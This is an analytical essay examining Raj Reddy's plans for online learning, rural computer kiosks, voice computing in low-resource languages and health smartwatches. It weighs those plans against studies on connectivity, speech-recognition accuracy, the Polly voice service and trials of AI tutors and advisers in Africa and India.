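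The university has also had trouble providing the close support that Reddy planned. In June 2022 thousands of students at the Basar campus, by then in the new state of Telangana, sat outside for a week to demand a permanent vice-chancellor, more teachers and better facilities. A month later, more than 100 students fell ill with food poisoning.

Reddy had always meant to go beyond one university, and in 2016 he proposed online learning from kindergarten to postgraduate level in every village. World-class teachers already gave free lessons on the web in almost any subject, and he asked whether India still needed traditional schools for the 26 million children born there each year. Pupils would learn at their own pace, with few examinations.

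The pandemic gave some idea of the difficulties. In August 2021 the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 children from poor Indian households for the report *Locked Out*. Only 8 per cent of the rural children were studying online regularly, and 37 per cent were not studying at all. About half of the rural families had no smartphone, but even in those that did, only 15 per cent of the children studied online regularly. Schools had improvised these lessons in an emergency, and Reddy's plan would have had mentors and better materials, but children with a phone and free lessons often do not study.

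### Whether access brings development

Shared computers had been in villages for several years when Reddy spoke to Mitra. Companies, charities and state governments had set up about 15,000 computer kiosks in rural India, where people could pay to use the internet, get official documents or look up crop prices. *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks* (Kuriyan and Toyama, 2007) brings together three years of work, mostly in India, including surveys of 300 kiosks and 1,000 customers and non-customers.

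Most kiosks struggled to stay open. Many villagers could not read the information or would not pay for it, and caste kept some people away. The kinds that lasted were computer schools, internet cafés, photo shops, and offices for government paperwork. Farming, health and government services together made up less than 10 per cent of use at some kiosks that offered a wide range of services. People preferred games, photographs and desktop publishing. The typical user was a fairly well-off, educated young man.

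The sample was not random. Kuriyan and Toyama note that people did use development services where operators promoted them consistently, and they found that an energetic operator mattered most. This is a difficulty for Reddy's franchises, which would supply training and money but still need a capable owner in every village.

Drawing on this experience, Kentaro Toyama, who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in Bangalore, later argued in *Can Technology End Poverty?* (2010) and the book *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions that people and institutions already have. He asks readers to imagine that they and a poor farmer each have an email account and must raise as much money as possible for charity. Readers would raise far more because they have richer friends, write better and know how to ask. Equal access can therefore widen existing gaps. On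 this view, a laptop helps a good school but does little for one where the teachers do not turn up.

Some careful studies have nevertheless found large gains from connectivity. The closest to Reddy's African plan is *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), in which Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen used data from 12 countries. As undersea cables reached the coast, places next to the existing land network got fast internet and places further away did not. Employment in the connected places rose by 3 to 13 per cent relative to the others, depending on the survey. Skilled jobs accounted for most of the increase, but people with little schooling gained too. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere.

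Kalvin Bahia and colleagues found something similar for mobile internet in *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2020). They followed Nigerian households from 2010 to 2016 as coverage spread. After at least a year of coverage, households consumed about 6 per cent more than they would have without it, and the gains were clearest in rural areas. Neither study was a randomised trial, and companies tend to build networks first where they expect growth, so both studies compared changes over time in places with and without a connection.

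*The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen's study of fishermen in Kerala, India, shows how a connection can raise incomes. Mobile phones reached one stretch of the coast after another between 1997 and 2001. Before that, a crew might land at a beach with too many fish and throw away part of its catch while buyers a few miles away had none. With phones, crews called ahead. The waste almost disappeared, profits rose by about 8 per cent and customers paid 4 per cent less.

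In *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India* (2010), Aparajita Goyal studied the ITC soybean kiosks that Prahalad had written about. Soybean prices in local markets rose by 1 to 3 per cent where the company opened kiosks, and farmers there planted more of the crop.

These results fit Toyama's argument because the fishermen already had boats and several markets within reach, and the farmers had a crop and, in ITC, a new buyer. Information alone can have much less effect. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten ran a randomised trial in 100 villages in Maharashtra, published in 2012 as *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*. Farmers who got a year of free text messages with prices, weather and crop advice did not sell their produce for significantly more than farmers without the messages.

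## Voice computing and AI for people who cannot read

Reddy proposes voice computing for people who cannot read, such as a farmer who has no use for even a free text message. He made the case for it in 2016 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting in Germany of prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists with young researchers. The Forum's *Could Amazon Echo improve life in a rural Indian village?* quotes him as saying there would be "no typing, no touching, no nothing".

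Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Echo, a tabletop speaker, were already on sale, but Reddy complained that companies had built them for the wrong people. They worked in "commercially-viable languages" such as English, whose speakers can mostly read and gain only some convenience. A speaker of isiXhosa, Uyghur or Haitian Creole who cannot read has far more to gain. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Three big ideas to change the world with Raj Reddy* describes these as "orphaned languages", some of which have no written form. Reddy said that "the technology exists" and thought companies could fairly quickly adapt Siri to these languages or make the Echo portable.

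### From speech to speech

Suppose a farmer asks in Maithili, a language of northern Bihar, how much urea to put on a field of wheat. A speech recogniser first turns the question into text. It learns to do this from transcribed recordings. *Unexplored Directions in Spoken Language Technology for Development* (Weber, Bali and colleagues, 2008) estimated that a good recogniser needed at least 100 hours of them, from a wide range of speakers. Many languages have no such collection, and some have no agreed spelling for transcribers to use. With too little data, the recogniser gets words wrong or misidentifies the language.

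A language model then produces an answer. If it handles Maithili poorly, another program has to translate the question into Hindi or English and the answer back. Both programs are trained mainly on written text, much of it from the web. Bengali has more than 280 million speakers but makes up less than 0.1 per cent of web text, according to ThePrint, and smaller languages have far less. Mistakes at this stage can sound fluent. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, gives an example from Malawi, where a model could translate a pregnant woman's words for "my water has broken" as "I have thrown away water".

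Finally, a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. Building one takes only several hours of one person's recorded speech and a pronunciation dictionary, but many languages lack even those. If the synthesiser garbles the dose, a farmer who cannot read cannot check it on a screen. Some newer systems convert speech directly to speech, without text in between, but they also learn from recordings.

Small error rates matter more than they seem to. If the recogniser gets each word right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance that it gets a whole six-word question right is that probability to the power of six:

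0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74  0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18

A speech recognizer that gets one word in 20 wrong transcribes about three quarters of such questions correctly, while one that gets one word in four wrong transcribes fewer than a fifth correctly. The true loss is smaller because real errors tend to cluster and a language model can often fill in a missing word, though it cannot safely guess whether the farmer said urea or potash.

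### Whether the technology existed

Speech recognition in English was very good by 2016. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system got 5.8 per cent of words wrong in telephone calls between strangers, against 5.9 per cent for professional transcribers. Researchers at IBM disputed the claim of parity in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Their own transcribers did better, and they called parity "a distant dream" for calls between friends and relatives. Nearly all the training recordings were of strangers, so even in English the systems had trouble with a kind of speech they had little data on.

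Reddy's evidence that speech-to-speech computing worked included a 2012 Microsoft demonstration that turned spoken English into spoken Mandarin, two of the world's largest languages. Microsoft said its recogniser still got one word in seven or eight wrong. In *Grand Challenges of AI*, Reddy (2019) described speech-to-speech translation among the top 100 languages, with less than 5 per cent error, as unfinished work. The method therefore existed in 2016, but not for most of the languages he was talking about.

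More recent studies have tested speech recognition in many Indian and African languages. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on unscripted conversations in 15 Indian languages, recorded from more than 36,000 speakers. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 freely available models on 39 African languages. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) covers Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali.

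| Speech tested | Year | Words wrong, best system |
|---|---|---|
| English, calls between strangers | 2016 | 5.8% |
| English, calls between friends and family | 2016 | 11.0% |
| Hindi | 2026 | 5.0% |
| Telugu | 2026 | 18.2% |
| Bhojpuri | 2026 | 18.4% |
| Maithili | 2026 | 24.7% |
| 39 African languages (median) | 2026 | 32% |
| Bambara | 2026 | 47.5% |

The tests are not strictly comparable. Bhogale and colleagues accepted alternative spellings, but Muchai and colleagues did not, and the African test left out commercial systems. But all the Indian figures come from the same test, and the best system for Maithili makes five times as many errors as the best for Hindi. Even for Telugu, Reddy's first language, which has about 80 million speakers, the error rate is only just under the 20 per cent that Bhogale and colleagues give as a common limit for practical use.

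Accuracy also varied with where speakers lived. Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region, had 55 to 65 per cent of their words misrecognised. Very short utterances also raised error rates. Amazon's rose from 10 per cent to 19 per cent when people spoke for less than two seconds, as they might when giving a command. Income made little difference. However, the speakers had signed up through an online platform and recorded themselves, so the sample probably contains few people who cannot read.

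Speech recognition has spread to new languages faster than its accuracy has improved. In November 2025 Meta released a free speech recogniser for more than 1,600 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, including 500 that no recogniser had covered before. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Omnilingual ASR* that it gets no more than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of the languages they tested, but in only 36 per cent of those with less than ten hours of training recordings. Speakers of other languages can add their own by supplying a handful of examples, though the results are worse than with full training.

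One character in ten is also a lenient standard, because a single wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. In the African test, the largest version of Meta's recogniser got 9 per cent of characters wrong but 34 per cent of words. That version is too big to run on a cheap phone, which would have to send the recording to a data centre. The smallest version ran about 85 times as fast but got 54 per cent of words wrong. Portable devices are more advanced in the big languages. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* describes smart glasses from the Indian company Sarvam AI that translate speech in 12 Indian languages, apparently without an internet connection.

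### Who would pay for the missing languages

Reddy blamed the gaps on companies' "wrong business model". He pointed out that almost a billion people live on less than $2 a day, so together they could spend billions of dollars a day if devices and online shops suited them.

Together, these people could spend at most just under $2 billion a day. Karnani's figure for the average consumption of people this poor puts the total at $1.25 billion a day when adjusted for local purchasing power, or about $0.3 billion at exchange rates. A new seller would also have to draw this money away from the village shop.

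The market for any single language is smaller still. A million people with 30 cents a day each, at market exchange rates, spend about $110 million a year. If a tenth of that went through a voice-operated shop that kept 5 per cent of each sale, the shop would earn $550,000. It would have to use this to pay for the speech system, customer service and any delivery costs it could not pass on. A company could do well in Hindi this way, but probably not in a language with a million poor speakers. Weber and colleagues warned in 2008 that the cost of good speech systems seemed impossible to recover from such customers.

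Reddy also expected online shopping to make goods cheaper in villages, where people often pay more than in cities. Victor Couture and colleagues tested this in China in *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2021). A large online retailer installed terminals in randomly chosen villages, each with a manager to help people order, and arranged deliveries. Villagers' incomes did not noticeably rise. The cost of living fell for a minority of households, who tended to be younger and richer, and the benefit came mainly from the deliveries. A voice interface would help people order, but villages would still need a delivery service.

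Foundations are now paying for some of the work that Reddy hoped the market would do. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of about 60 organisations, including Google, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, that wants 3.4 billion people to be able to use AI in their own language within five years. The foundation writes in *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* that "the barrier is no longer the technology," which is close to what Reddy said ten years earlier. That is premature for a language in which software still gets half the words wrong, but the main thing missing is recordings, which money can buy. Companies are funding some of them. Google, for example, is paying for more than 150,000 hours in total, collected from every district of India. The foundation adds that people will also need electricity, a connection and a cheap device.

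### Polly

A voice service can also work without speech recognition. Polly, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Lahore University of Management Sciences launched in Pakistan, worked on any telephone. A caller recorded up to 15 seconds of speech, heard it played back in a funny voice, such as a drunk chipmunk's, and could press keys to send the result to a friend. Polly telephoned the friend, who could reply, forward the message or make a new one.

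The aim was to teach people with little schooling to use voice services, and then offer them something more useful. In *Job Opportunities through Entertainment*, Raza, Ul Haq and colleagues (2013) picked out newspaper advertisements for low-skilled jobs each day, read them aloud in Urdu and added them to the menu. They started the service in May 2012 by calling five people who had used an earlier version. Within a week, calls filled all the available lines.

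By mid-September Polly had reached 85,000 people, and 27,000 of them had used the job service, playing its 530 advertisements 279,000 times. This is good evidence that entertainment can "smuggle" a more useful service into people's lives, as Kalil had said of the PCtvt. After a year Polly had 165,000 users, according to Raza. In follow-up calls, 32 of the 70 people who described their education had no more than primary schooling, so Polly was reaching at least some of the people Reddy had in mind.

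The evidence that Polly helped its users is much weaker. About 57 per cent of those asked had listened to job advertisements, but only a few had applied. Most of the others were not interested in the jobs or did not trust the advertisements, and some listened just to pass the time. Two people said friends had found work through Polly, but the researchers could not confirm this. Women were also largely missing, and men made 87 per cent of the recordings in a sample from the free line. Only 31 per cent of users came back on the second day, and only 1 per cent after 36 days.

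Few people would pay to use Polly. The free line called users back, and a typical three-minute call cost the team about 7 cents. When the researchers limited free calls, most users called less instead of paying. In the last week of the study, Polly handled about 2,200 free calls a day and 160 paid ones. Some people paid for a call just to leave a message cursing the limit. Callers had little reason to spend money on the same joke again and again, although Reddy expected poor people to spend 5 per cent of their income on entertainment.

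Polly's simplicity made it easy to adapt. A later version provided Ebola information in eleven languages in Guinea. Adding a language requires someone to read the script aloud, whereas a speech recogniser needs hours of transcribed speech. *An Empirical Comparison of Technologically Mediated* (2022) reports on another project in Pakistan, in which a voice entertainment service did better on most measures than posters, radio, television and automated calls at bringing people to a maternal-health hotline. The hotline had 21,770 users in 11 weeks. The trial measured how many people called, but did not measure the health of mothers or babies.

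Polly still required key presses, which Reddy wanted to eliminate. Earlier trials had produced conflicting results on whether people with little schooling do better with keys or speech. Health workers in Pakistan completed more tasks by speaking, while farmers in India did better with the keypad.

### Trials of newer AI services

The main reason to use AI is that a recorded menu cannot answer a question nobody anticipated. The closest recent service to Reddy's idea is KasaHealth, a voice app that answers young people's questions about sexual and reproductive health in three Ghanaian languages. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 50 people, of whom 92 per cent said they would recommend the app and 72 per cent rated the translation good or excellent. The ratings show that people liked the app, but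 not that they learned anything correct from it. Poor translation is also a serious fault in an app that gives advice on contraception.

Much of the work on voice computing for farmers is still about recognising words accurately. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) tested speech recognition on farm recordings in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, using a score that gives extra weight to farming terms. Several people often talk at once in these recordings, and picking out the main speaker cut errors by up to 66 per cent.

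Larger trials have measured results, but with users who could read. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Nigerian secondary schools, where pupils practised English with a chatbot after school for six weeks, guided by teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short programme. Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with better marks gained more than the rest.

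In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues report testing an AI system in Nairobi that checked clinicians' decisions across nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had the system made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment, but their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better afterwards. Patients did not need to read or own a phone, because the clinician used the system for them. Weber and colleagues had recommended this kind of arrangement for speech technology, and at present it looks safer than having patients use, on their own, a speech recogniser that gets a third of the words wrong.

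Advice from AI can also do harm. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues describe giving Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, and those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. Toyama's argument that technology amplifies existing differences predicts the gap, but not that the weaker businesses would do worse with the adviser than without it.

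Reddy warns against relying on AI's answers. In a recent talk, reported in IIIT Hyderabad's *Einstein in Your Pocket*, he imagined every student with a personal AI tutor and said that lecturers could already halve the content of their lectures. But he added that the models make mistakes ("You cannot simply trust them"), so students would still need an education to check the answers. People who cannot read are least able to do this, because they cannot look up a second source. IIIT Hyderabad's *AI to catalyze technology-driven social change in rural India* describes a speech service that lets poor pupils ask questions from a basic phone. A teacher may be the only check these pupils have on the answers.

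### A day's work in an hour

Reddy claims more broadly that AI could make the whole world richer. In December 2024 he argued in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity* that with AI, everyone could in theory do a day's work in an hour, and that if people kept working full days, they would do ten times as much and create ten times the wealth.

This assumes that AI speeds up everything a person does. If it makes a share *s* of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, total output rises by a factor of

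1 / ((1 − s) + s/10)

The factor is 1.8 for an office worker who can hand over half the job to AI, and 1.1 for a farm labourer who spends a tenth of the day on tasks AI can help with. Robots could eventually raise the labourer's figure by doing physical work such as weeding, which a voice assistant cannot do.

Quanta asked how the gains could reach people who are not already wealthy. Reddy replied that "the unequal distribution will always be there", but that ten times the wealth would mean more money and opportunity for more people. When he was a child, most people in his village had no shirts, and now everyone there dresses well. His answer is fair if all incomes rise together. Someone earning $1,000 a year would then earn $10,000, which would change their life even if someone earning $50,000 went up to $500,000.

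So far, people in rich countries use AI more. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the global South. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest, though from a low base. But economists at the International Monetary Fund, who modelled AI's effect on growth in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), found that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones, because they have more jobs that AI can help with and better access to the technology.

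Reddy told Quanta that workers displaced by AI should keep their old pay for ten years, after which it could gradually fall to half. If companies objected, governments should tax them more and use the money to move people into essential work, such as installing solar panels or teaching sustainable farming in Mali. However, Mali cannot tax an AI company in California. It would depend on a rich country to collect the money and send it abroad, and Pollard (2026), in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*, reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest nations cut their development aid in 2025.

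### The health watch

Reddy also wants everyone to wear a smartwatch that monitors their health, so that governments can contain a pandemic without lockdowns. A watch would cost up to $100, of which the wearer would pay $10 and public funds the rest, though he said in the same answer that the watch should be free. For someone living on a dollar a day, $10 is ten days' income, and a $90 subsidy for each of 8 billion people comes to $720 billion.

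Reddy told Quanta Magazine that the data would be anonymous and that people would share it only by opting in. He also said that governments should require the watch, and that during a pandemic nobody should board a bus or plane without a "clean passport" on it. These requirements conflict with his assurances. A pass has to show that a particular person is healthy, so the data behind it cannot be fully anonymous, and someone who needs the bus to get to work is not free to refuse.

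When Quanta said that companies and governments have often misused technology, especially among marginalised people, Reddy answered that new technology always causes problems until rules catch up. He gave the example of early drivers, who killed people before governments introduced driving licences. The comparison suits careless users, but not a government that misuses data, because the government also makes the rules.

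A compulsory watch could unintentionally harm poor people. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that hospital devices that measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin missed low levels in 11.7 per cent of readings from Black patients, against 3.6 per cent from white patients. Smartwatches measure oxygen in a similar way. India has also tried requiring electronic proof of identity before people can collect subsidised food. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues report a randomised trial of this change covering 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand. The fingerprint check did not by itself reduce theft from the programme, and people who had not registered an ID beforehand lost 10 per cent of their benefits.
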